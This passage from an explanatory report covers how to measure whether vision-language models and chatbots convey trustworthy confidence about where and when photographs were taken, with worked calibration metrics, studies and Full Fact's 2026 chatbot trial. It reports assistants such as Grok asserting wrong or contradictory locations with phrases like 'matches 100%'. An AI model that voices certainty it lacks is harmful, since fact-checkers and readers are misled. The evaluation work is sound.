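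| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Heavy loss of resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The AUROC of 0.92 in the first row depends on a single mistake. It means only that the one wrong answer had less internal confidence than about 91 of the 99 right ones, and a different mistake could have ranked anywhere. The published margin of error, 0.86 to 0.97, can't reflect this because Ferdous calculated it by resampling the same 100 answers, with the same single error. The rows for glare, blur and resolution are better evidence, with 7 to 13 errors each, and they support the same conclusion.

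Stated confidence failed because it hardly varied, averaging between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, even in severe low light, where the model did no better than guessing. Internal confidence also failed in severe low light, dropping by only about 6 points while accuracy fell by 77. SmolVLM rarely stated a usable confidence number, and its internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less reliably, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.96.

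Two other studies suggest that the advantage of internal signals depends on the model and the method. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested five larger open models on about 30,000 questions, including some about everyday scenes, medical images and financial charts. Its best probe had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for asking the model how confident it was. But P(True), which also uses the model's token probabilities, reached only 0.56.

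Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better than agreement with three extra answers did. On 100 trivia questions, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for two model families, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. Three extra answers allow only a few possible levels of agreement, which may have lowered that method's scores. The two models also made only 17 errors between them.

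None of these experiments tested models on where or when a photograph was taken. A food question has four possible answers, but a street could be in any of thousands of towns, and the model can also choose how specific to be. Ferdous's models had to pick an option, so the test couldn't show whether they would have abstained. The low-light result is probably the most relevant to provenance, since people often film protests and bombings at night. An evaluator should check both kinds of confidence on labelled photographs like those users submit, including dark ones.

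### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Agreement among samples shows that a model is consistent, but not that its answer is correct. All the samples come from the same model and the same picture, so anything that misleads the model once may mislead it every time. If a user asks, "Is this the Izmir earthquake?", the prompt for all 20 samples contains that hint. If a model was trained on far more pictures of Pope Francis than of Pope Leo, repeating the question doesn't correct the imbalance.

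Tan and colleagues measured how often text models repeat the same wrong answer. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, other errors became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

By definition, no test of agreement can detect such errors. The other methods also performed worse on them, as these AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions show.

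| Method | Errors that varied between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between groups of answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

A second model can help catch errors that the first makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. An evaluator could therefore treat disagreement between two assistants as a warning, even when each gives consistent answers. This may work less well for photographs, because both models can see a misleading sign in the picture.

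Reasoning before answering can make a model's errors harder to detect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, keeping everything else the same, on five sets of mathematics, science and general questions. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match, typically by about 13 percentage points. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the total number of misleading agreements need not rise. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, high token probability predicted a right answer without reasoning and a wrong one with it. Evaluators who measure internal confidence in a product's fast mode should therefore measure it again in its "thinking" mode.

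A model may also give consistent answers because it has ignored the picture. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran each question twice, once with the image and once with a black rectangle in its place. Training their probe to give right answers less confidence when the picture was missing raised its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79. The method requires access to the model's activations, but an evaluator can try a simpler version through a public interface. If the assistant names Izmir as often for a black rectangle as for the photograph, the answer probably comes from the question. If it replies that the image is blank, the test is inconclusive.

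### Whether the model "knows" it is unsure

Ferdous's results support the claim that token probabilities contain information about errors that the stated numbers leave out. This is narrower than the paper's title, which says that small models know when they are wrong. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, found something similar in text models. Training a model to state its confidence greatly reduced overconfident errors while accuracy barely changed, and an analysis of the activations suggested that the training had sharpened a pattern already there.

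A signal can predict a model's errors without reflecting self-knowledge. Blurred photographs of ordinary streets are hard for every model, so a signal that only detects blur will predict errors. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which a model counts as introspecting only if it judges its own state better than another model can from the same outside information.

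*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to probes trained to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probes used either the model's own activations or those of a different model that had read the same question. On ordinary test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. The researchers suspected this was because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, as they did for about 80% of the factual ones. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

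Recognising a place is probably more like recalling a fact than solving an equation, so some of this private information may exist for photographs too. However, the experiment used only text, and it shows what researchers can extract from a model's activations rather than what the model can report about itself.

Direct tests of models' self-reports have had uneven results. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), eight open models reported on their own computation and gave their confidence in each report. Confidence predicted whether the report was right for only two models, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.59. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, citing one experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour showed signs of access to internal information, and another in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own token probabilities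 no better than they matched other models' probabilities. For vision-language models, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence often hardly changes when the preceding reasoning changes.

An evaluator can run a simple version of the stricter test on provenance claims. After an assistant names a place and says how sure it is, the evaluator gives a second model the same photograph and the proposed place, but not the assistant's confidence, and asks it to estimate the chance that the place is right. If these estimates separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the assistant's stated confidence does, that confidence may be useful, but it is not evidence of introspection.

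## Computing calibration and reading the results

Once an evaluator has marked each claim right or wrong and given it a confidence, a few standard measures summarise how well confidence matches accuracy. The confidence can be the probability that readers attach to a hedge or the model's internal confidence, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

Suppose an assistant names a city for each of 200 photographs. In a survey, its users take a flat assertion to mean a 95% chance of being correct, "probably" to mean 70% and "possibly" to mean 40%.

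| Wording | Claims | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 80 | 56 | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| "Probably" | 70 | 42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| "Possibly" | 50 | 22 | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| All claims | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.725 | +0.125 |

The claims that sound surer are right more often, but readers would trust the flat assertions far too much.

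### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of claims, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where *n*ₖ is the number of claims in group *k* and *N* is the total. With each wording as a group,

ECE = 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.145.

The vertical bars remove the sign, so ECE doesn't show whether the assistant is overconfident or underconfident. The overall gap, 0.125, is smaller because the assistant is slightly underconfident when it says "possibly", which offsets part of its overconfidence elsewhere. ECE is never smaller than the overall gap, which is a useful check on published figures.

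ECE also doesn't measure discrimination. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy brings ECE to zero.

### The Brier score

The Brier score works on single claims, so it needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *z*, which is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one:

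Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)².

A lower score is better. A flat assertion adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is wrong. In total, the flat assertions add 21.8, the "probably" claims 17.5 and the "possibly" claims 12.4. The sum is 51.7, and dividing by 200 gives a score of 0.2585. The 24 wrong flat assertions account for more than 40% of the sum.

Saying "60%" every time would score

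0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24,

which is better. By this measure, the assistant's three levels of wording are worse than a single uninformative number.

The score can be split to show why. When all the claims in a group have the same confidence,

Brier score = reliability − resolution + *a*(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the overall accuracy. Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared differences between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Here the sum is 0.0289 − 0.0104 + 0.24 = 0.2585. The overconfidence costs almost three times as much as the sorting gains.

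*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a case in which ECE and the Brier score ranked two confidence signals differently. On 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly, stated confidence had a lower ECE than a signal based on consensus among answers, because it stayed close to 28%. The consensus signal, with an ECE of about 0.07, had twice the resolution of stated confidence and a better Brier score.

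*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the Brier score partly because it is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. But the score also depends on how hard the questions are. An assistant that is right 95% of the time and always says "95%" scores 0.0475, while one that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated and neither separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

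A model with very low accuracy can also get a good score. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 answered 23.1% of four-option questions in Chinese correctly, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its Brier score in Chinese was the second best among the non-English languages because its average confidence was also about 23%. The paper advises against interpreting calibration measures where accuracy is at or below chance. That advice could apply to claims about the exact date an image or video was captured.

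### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. An evaluator can calculate it by pairing every right claim with every wrong one:

AUROC = (*W* + *T* / 2) / (number of pairs),

where *W* is the number of pairs in which the right claim has higher confidence and *T* is the number of ties. The example has 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. The right claim has stronger wording in 4,312 of them, and 3,136 are ties, so

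AUROC = (4,312 + 1,568) / 9,600 = 0.61.

This figure is only a little better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A third of all pairs are ties because the assistant uses only three wordings. Using more wordings could raise the figure if the extra distinctions reflected real differences in accuracy.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it would stay the same if readers took all three wordings to mean much higher confidence.

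### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows what happens when someone acts only on the surest claims. For any confidence threshold *t*,

coverage(*t*) = claims with confidence of at least *t* / all claims,

risk(*t*) = wrong claims among those kept / claims kept.

| Claims kept | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flat assertions | 80 of 200 = 40% | 24 of 80 = 30% |
| Flat assertions and "probably" | 150 of 200 = 75% | 52 of 150 = 35% |
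| All | 100% | 80 of 200 = 40% |

This may be the most practical of the four measures for an editor. If a newsroom can accept errors in at most 10% of the locations it publishes, this assistant's claims are too unreliable at every level of hedging, because even its unhedged claims are wrong 30% of the time.

The area under the curve summarizes it in a single number, and lower is better. If the evaluator fills in the curve by choosing at random among claims with the same wording, the area is about 0.33. It would be 0.40 if the wording carried no information, and about 0.09 if every right claim ranked above every wrong one.

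Photographs on which the assistant abstained also belong in the total. If the assistant had declined to name a city for 50 more photographs, its flat assertions would cover 80 of 250, or 32%.

The next table applies the measures to four assistants that give the same 200 answers and differ only in the confidence they convey. The last three columns show why an evaluator needs more than ECE.

| Confidence conveyed | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Risk at 40% coverage |
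|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 70% and 40%, as above | 0.145 | 0.259 | 0.61 | 30% |
| 60% for every claim | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 70%, 60% and 44%, matching each group's accuracy | 0 | 0.230 | 0.61 | 30% |
| 99%, 98% and 97% | 0.382 | 0.384 | 0.61 | 30% |

The second and third assistants have the same ECE, but only the third helps readers find the errors. The third and fourth sort answers equally well, but the fourth would lead readers to believe nearly everything it says.

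### Why ECE often follows accuracy

If a model's confidence is always high, its ECE depends almost entirely on its accuracy. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% has an ECE of 0.05 when 85% of its answers are correct and 0.50 when 40% are correct.

Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, found this pattern in eight vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models picked a dog, a basket or an abstract shape from a set of similar pictures and rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. They received a full description, a partial one or none, and in most versions they could ask questions. Their confidence fell when they had less information, but it usually stayed above their accuracy.

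The rank correlation between ECE and accuracy was −0.96, so ranking the results by ECE nearly reversed their ranking by accuracy. Because ECE added little information beyond accuracy, Wang and Rambow relied mainly on calibration plots, also called reliability diagrams. These show each group's accuracy against its confidence, so a point below the diagonal means overconfidence.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme case. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an internal confidence of about 0.999 on all 2,000 answers in each of two image tasks. Its ECE was 0.443 on the first task, where 55.6% of its answers were right, and 0.087 on the second, where 91.1% were right. A developer who saw only the 0.087 might conclude that the model's confidence was fairly trustworthy. On the second task, a smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, had an ECE of 0.431 because it was underconfident. It was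 right 92.2% of the time, but its confidence was mostly between 0.37 and 0.63.

Calibration plots don't always show which kind of confidence is better. In Ferdous's test with food photographs, the plots for stated and internal confidence looked the same on undamaged images, because the model was nearly always right and both kinds of confidence were nearly always high. ECE was between about 0.02 and 0.12 for both in most conditions, so it didn't show the advantage of internal confidence either. In severe low light, ECE rose to 0.65 for stated confidence, which is the difference between the model's stated confidence of 87% and its accuracy of 22%.

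A low ECE also doesn't show that a model's confidence comes from what it found in the picture. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* examined a training method that cut the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model from 0.402 to 0.081. When the researchers then hid the model's own reasoning from it, its confidence went up on nine of ten test sets.

### Choosing the groups

To compute ECE from numerical confidence, the evaluator has to divide the scale into bins. Ten equal bins are common, but because models tend to use only a few round numbers, a small change in the boundaries can move many answers into a different bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that going from 10 bins to 20 changed GPT-5.2's ECE on a set of general-knowledge questions by up to about 13%. An evaluator can instead use the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, as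 *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) does.

Hedges avoid this problem because each phrase is already a group, but the ECE still depends on the probability that readers attach to each phrase. With the most common answers from Wark's survey (75% for "probably" and 50% for "possibly"), the ECE in the example would be 0.1675 instead of 0.145. AUROC and the risk-coverage curve would not change, because the order of the hedges is the same. An evaluator who is unsure how readers understand a phrase can report ECE for a range of probabilities.

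Grouping claims too broadly can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose readers take "probably" to mean 70%, and an assistant's "probably" claims are right 90 times out of 100 for countries and 50 times out of 100 for cities. Together, the claims are right 70% of the time, so the ECE is zero. When the two groups are measured separately, each has a gap of 20 points, and readers trust the city claims too much.

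The groups should also depend on what the assistant said or what the user could see, not on the true answer. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answered 13,077 yes-or-no questions about a dialogue between two people with different maps. Its ECE was 0.174 overall, but 0.094 when the right answer was "yes" and 0.403 when it was "no". This split shows the model leaned towards "yes", but it is weaker evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model can produce a similar split.

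To find out how far users can trust "probably Spain", the evaluator should group the answers by the country that the assistant named. Suppose 100 photographs show similar streets, 80 in Spain and 20 in Portugal, and the assistant says "Spain, 80% sure" every time. It is perfectly calibrated. But if the evaluator groups the photographs by true country, the assistant seems underconfident about Spain, where it is always right, and badly overconfident about Portugal, where it is always wrong. Grouping by true country is still useful for finding places the assistant overlooks.

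### How many claims are enough

Even 200 claims leave a lot of uncertainty once they are divided by wording. In the example, flat assertions are 70% accurate, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the gap from 95% is clearly real. "Probably" is at 60%, give or take 11 points, and "possibly" is at 44%, give or take 14. Both ranges include the values that readers expect (70% and 40%). The evaluator can therefore say that the flat assertions are overconfident, but needs more data to judge the two hedges. The AUROC of 0.61 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08.

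Small samples also raise ECE. A group's accuracy almost never matches its confidence exactly, and ECE counts every chance difference as an error. If the assistant were perfectly calibrated, with groups of the same size, its ECE would still average about 0.04 on 200 claims and about 0.12 on 20 claims. The latter is close to the overconfident assistant's 0.145. An evaluator comparing two products should use the same number of claims for each and check that the difference is larger than chance would produce.

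AUROC is undefined when a model makes no errors. Ferdous left out conditions in which Qwen2-VL made too few errors, and noted that these omissions weren't evidence of good calibration. With 100 images per condition, some of the AUROC ranges for SmolVLM were too wide to be useful. In mild glare, for instance, its AUROC could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.32 to 0.94.

### TimeSpot's calibration results

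TimeSpot, the collection of 1,455 everyday scenes, is one of the few sources of calibration figures for both place and time. Wasi and colleagues report ECE for four models. The table adds each model's accuracy on daylight phase and the range of average confidence consistent with its ECE and accuracy.

| Model | Continent | Country | Season | Daylight phase | Accuracy on daylight phase | Possible average confidence |
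|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.042 | 0.085 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 32% | 26–37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 42% | 38–46% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.110 | 0.095 | 34% | 24–43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 37% | 30–44% |

The two proprietary models have lower ECE than the two open ones in every column. The paper's main text gives the proprietary models' range as 0.021 to 0.042 for continent and 0.038 to 0.063 for daylight phase. The upper end for daylight phase should be 0.051, because 0.063 is GPT-4o mini's figure for season.

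The figures reported by Wasi and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that calibration gets worse as the questions become more detailed, from continent to daylight phase. All four models are worse calibrated on country than on continent, but calibration is also worse on country than on season or daylight phase, and both open models have a slightly lower ECE for daylight phase than for continent.

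The low ECE figures for daylight phase are hard to explain. Since ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Flash must have had an average confidence between 38% and 46%. That would be unusually low for a vision-language model. If it had averaged 85%, its ECE would have been at least 0.43. Yet the paper describes all the models as systematically overconfident, especially on questions about time.

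Knowing how the researchers obtained the confidence might resolve this, but the calibration appendix refers only to "confidence scores". The researchers prompted the models for nine facts about the picture and "nothing else", so the models didn't state a confidence in those answers. The scores could be token probabilities, answers to a separate question, or values the researchers had already adjusted. These would measure different things, and none would show how an assistant hedges in conversation. Until the method is clear, the figures are weak evidence that any of these models is well calibrated when it estimates the time of day.

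### Checking a claimed location

Users often ask an assistant to confirm a place that someone else has named. Zhang and Wang tested models on this task in GeoVerify, using the same street-level photographs as their study of location hints. For each photograph, a model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the photographer took it within 150 metres of a named place, and give a confidence from 0 to 1. The tolerance roughly matches the distance at which ride-hailing and delivery companies treat a driver as having arrived, because such companies might use photographs to confirm drop-offs.

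Some of the named places were within 150 metres. The others were decoys in five distance bands, from just over 150 metres to 6 kilometres away. Where possible, Zhang and Wang chose decoys that people mention about as often as the true place when saying where they are, so that a model couldn't reject them just for being too obscure or too well known. The prompt gave only the name of the place, without its city or coordinates, so a wrong answer could mean that the model misjudged the photograph or didn't know where the named place was.

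The five models gave 6,270 answers about 100 photographs from 90 sites. The researchers ran two control tests to check that the models were using the pictures. With a plain grey image in place of the photograph, the models rejected every claim. With a photograph from another continent, they accepted 5.0% of claims, compared with 37.7% of the decoys in the main test. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception, accepting 18.1% of the claims in the wrong-continent test, just under the 20% threshold the researchers had set in advance for declaring the test invalid.

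### Separating sensitivity from bias

A model that always answers "no" rejects every decoy without looking at the picture. To separate the ability to tell true claims from false ones from a general tendency to say "yes", Zhang and Wang used signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It starts with two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of true claims that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of decoys that it accepts. Then

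*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(69%) is about 0.5 and *z*(31%) is about −0.5. A model that accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of decoys therefore has a *d*′ of about 1 and a *c* of 0.

The first measure, *d*′, is sensitivity. It is 0 when the model accepts decoys as often as true claims, and Zhang and Wang treat 1 as the minimum for useful discrimination. The second, *c*, is response bias. It is negative when the model tends to accept claims and positive when it tends to reject them.

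| Model | True claims accepted | Decoys accepted | *d*′ at 150–300 m | *d*′ at 3–6 km | *c* at 150–300 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 0.68 | 2.36 | −1.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.32 | 1.95 | +0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.51 | 1.13 | +0.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.24 | 1.07 | −0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 0.22 | 0.82 | −0.68 |
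| All five, pooled | 69.9% | 37.7% | 0.33 | 1.20 | −0.36 |

No model reached a *d*′ of 1 in the nearest band, where the decoy is about a street away. Gemini 3.6 Flash came closest, but its *d*′ and *c* imply that it accepted about 79% of these nearby decoys. Gemini first reached 1 at 300 to 700 metres, Claude Opus 5 at 700 metres to 1.5 kilometres, and the two Qwen models at 3 to 6 kilometres, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did not reach 1 in any band.

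The models' ranking by accuracy would depend on what share of the claims were true. These figures come from applying the acceptance rates in the table to two possible mixtures of true and false claims.

| Share of claims that are true | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% | 83% | 90% |

Gemini is better than Claude Opus 5 at telling true claims from decoys in every distance band. But when few claims are true, Claude Opus 5 has higher accuracy because it says "no" more often, and a program that ignores the photograph has higher accuracy than either. Most of the claims in GeoVerify were false, so raw accuracy would have been misleading there for the same reason. Accuracy does rank the two models correctly when half the claims are true, as the first row of the table shows, so Zhang and Wang overstate the problem when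 they argue that any measure that doesn't separate sensitivity from bias would put them in the wrong order.

Before running the test, the researchers also decided to call the result informative only if *d*′ was below 0.5 in the nearest band and above 1.5 in the farthest. The pooled figures were 0.33 and 1.20, so they reported the result as inconclusive. A simple average of the five models would also have missed the second condition, at 1.47. Only Claude Opus 5 met both conditions. The rule concerned the overall pattern across distances, so the inconclusive result doesn't affect the finding that every model was poor at rejecting decoys a street away.

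### Confidence in false acceptances

The models were usually confident when they accepted a false claim. Of the false acceptances, 83.8% had a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Their median confidence was 0.85, compared with 0.95 for correct acceptances.

The share varied greatly by model: 9.8% for Claude Opus 5, 65.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 97.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 99.5% for Qwen3-VL-235B and 100% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The pooled figure gives more weight to models that accepted more decoys. A simple average of the five is 74%. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is the least certain because the model answered about a third as many questions as the others and accepted few decoys, so 9.8% represents only about 4 of 41 cases.

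These percentages say how many errors were confident, which is different from how many confident answers were errors. A user who gets a confident "yes" needs the second figure, and it depends on how many of the claims are true. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 44.4% of true claims and 18.8% of decoys, always with high confidence for the decoys. If half the claims are true, at most 70% of its confident acceptances would be right:

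0.5 × 0.444 / (0.5 × 0.444 + 0.5 × 0.188) = 0.70.

If only one claim in ten is true, the figure falls to 21%. The same model, with the same stated confidence, would therefore be much less reliable for a fact-checker who mostly receives doubtful captions than for someone sorting their own holiday photos.

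## Testing deployed assistants on news photographs and video

People who want to check a news picture use a finished product, such as the ChatGPT app or the Grok account on X. The company behind it adds instructions that users don't see, may connect it to web search or recent posts, and can replace the underlying model at any time. A calibration result for one vision-language model therefore may not apply to the products built on it. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a similar difference for text claims. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

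### Full Fact's 2026 trial

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) about the claims it was checking. Just before publishing each article, reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask, sent it to the chatbots and assessed the answers. They asked again after publication. They sent the questions through an application programming interface (API) rather than the chatbots' apps.

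Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Its published list has 33 entries from before an article appeared and 6 from afterwards, and one entry can cover several models. Most of the entries are not about place or date.

| What the chatbots got wrong | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Place, date or event in real images and footage | 10 | 1 |
| Fake or fictional images and footage taken as real | 16 | 3 |
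| Real footage called AI-generated | 1 | 1 |
| Claims that don't depend on an image | 6 | 1 |

A few entries fit more than one row. For instance, ChatGPT mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier. The table lists this as fiction taken as real, but it is also an error about the source. Five of the six later entries repeat an earlier error, so the list contains fewer than 39 separate mistakes.

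The ten early entries about place, date or event include 23 wrong answers, because several models often failed on the same item. Two Gemini models and Grok placed a Russian gas explosion in Belfast. All three Gemini models and ChatGPT dated a September 2025 Unite the Kingdom march to May 2026, when another march under that name took place. Some of these answers probably repeated false claims in circulation. Others are harder to explain that way, such as when Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a traffic jam in Armenia for the Burning Man festival in Nevada.

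These results don't give an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked. If it asked each of the five models about 20 real pictures and clips, the 23 wrong answers out of 100 would be an error rate of 23%. If it asked each about 100, the rate would be less than 5%. The list also leaves out minor errors.

For the same reason, the list can't be used to rank the products. Grok accounts for seven of the 23 wrong answers and ChatGPT for two, but ChatGPT may have declined to answer more often. Full Fact also asked about claims it had chosen to check, many of them false, so a model that tends to reject captions' claims could do well.

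### What changed after the fact-checks appeared

The second round of questions had mixed results. Every model that had been wrong about the fake Ryanair picture or the miscaptioned Green Party video corrected itself. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's article when they rejected an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances. But two Gemini models still said a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave the wrong year for the Unite the Kingdom march. Grok corrected one false statement about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

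A correct answer in the second round may show only that the assistant found the fact-check. That helps someone who asks a week later, but it is weak evidence of how the assistant will handle a new picture. An auditor should therefore report the two rounds separately.

Some apparent corrections could also be due to chance. If a model gives the right answer half the time, half of its wrong answers will be right on a second try even if nothing has changed. Asking each question several times in both rounds reduces this problem. The auditor can also retest the model on similar pictures that have no published fact-check. Suppose wrong answers fall from 40% to 15% on the fact-checked pictures and from 40% to 30% on the others. The fact-checks would then account for about 15 of the 25 points, and changes to the product could explain the rest.

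### The companies' objections

OpenAI told Full Fact that testing through an API doesn't reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience. It also objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google objected that the trial tested outdated models through a developer channel that few people use, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. X did not respond.

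OpenAI's point about links matters most for claims about place and date. If a model received only the post's caption, its answer is little evidence of how well it interprets photographs. But people paste links into chatbots, and a product that can't open a link should tell the user that instead of naming a city.

Google's objection is partly valid for the two 2.5 models. But Full Fact describes Gemini 3 as Google's latest generation at the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in four of the ten early entries about place, date or event. Google's retest is weak evidence of what users would have seen earlier, because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company. The fact-checks were online by then, and the website may have retrieved them.

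### Designing an audit of the product

An audit of what users see should go through the app, from a new account with no earlier conversations that could contain hints. This is slow, because a person may have to enter each question by hand. The API makes it easier to repeat questions and keep the same model version, so an auditor can run the whole test set through the API and a random sample of it through the app. If claims hedged with "probably" are right 70% of the time through the API but 50% of the time through the app, only the 50% figure describes what users get.

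The auditor should test the same pictures under two separate conditions, uploading the file and pasting the link. If an assistant correctly identifies where a photograph was taken when given the file but repeats the caption when given the link, the fault is in how the product opens links.

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) describes a user who asked Grok whether a photograph of a girl begging for food was from 2014. Grok said yes and identified her as a Yazidi fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq. Associated Press photographer Abdel Kareem Hana had taken the picture in Gaza on 26 July 2025. The leading question can't fully explain the error, because Grok gave a similar answer to someone who only asked it to identify the photo. An auditor could compare answers to "Where and when was this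 taken?" and "Is this from 2014?" to measure how much the suggested date affects them.

Alex Mahadevan, who directs the MediaWise project at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, recommends asking narrow questions such as "What details are unclear or uncertain?" rather than "Is this real?" That is sensible advice for a journalist, but an audit of ordinary use also has to include broad questions because many people ask them.

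### Repeating questions and changing the language

An assistant can sound certain in one answer about a video and contradict it in another. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) tracks Grok's answers about one video of a bombed school in Minab, Iran. On 1 March 2026, Grok told one user that the video showed the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. It told others that the video showed a 2021 attack in Kabul, and later the same day it correctly named Minab. Grok's wording did not indicate which answer was right, since it wrote that the details "all match exactly" with Peshawar and that the footage "matches 100%" with Minab.

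These answers came from different questions and possibly different search results, so they don't measure the model's internal confidence. The auditor can test how stable the product is by repeating one question at different times of day, when search results may have changed.

Testers need to take the same care with language, because an assistant can give different answers in different languages. In *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, the Persian-language fact-checking group Factnameh reports that Grok gave users conflicting answers about a clip of missiles raining down. In English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. In Arabic, it linked the clip to Gaza and said it had nothing to do with Iran. Both answers were wrong. The clip appeared to be AI-generated, in which case it had no true place or date of capture.

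Mahadevan explains that the model guesses partly from the words of the question, so changing the language can change its answer. That is plausible, but Grok also gives conflicting answers within one language. Asking the question ten times in each language would help distinguish an effect of language from chance. If Grok named Israel in nine of the English runs and Gaza in nine of the Arabic ones, the language, or the web pages it leads to, would be the likely cause. If it named each place about half the time in both languages, chance would be enough to explain the difference.

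Repeated answers about one picture, like several photographs of one street, add less precision than their number suggests. If an auditor asks *m* times about each picture and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for one picture, the effective sample size is

number of answers / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

If an assistant gives five answers about each of 200 photographs, and the correlation between answers about the same photograph is 0.8, the 1,000 answers provide as much information as about 1,000 / 4.2 = 238 independent ones. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an extreme case from June 2025, in which users tagged Grok 353 times about a single AI-generated video of a destroyed airport and received 312 replies. Grading all 312 would show how consistent Grok was about that video, but not how it handles others.

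### Recording the version

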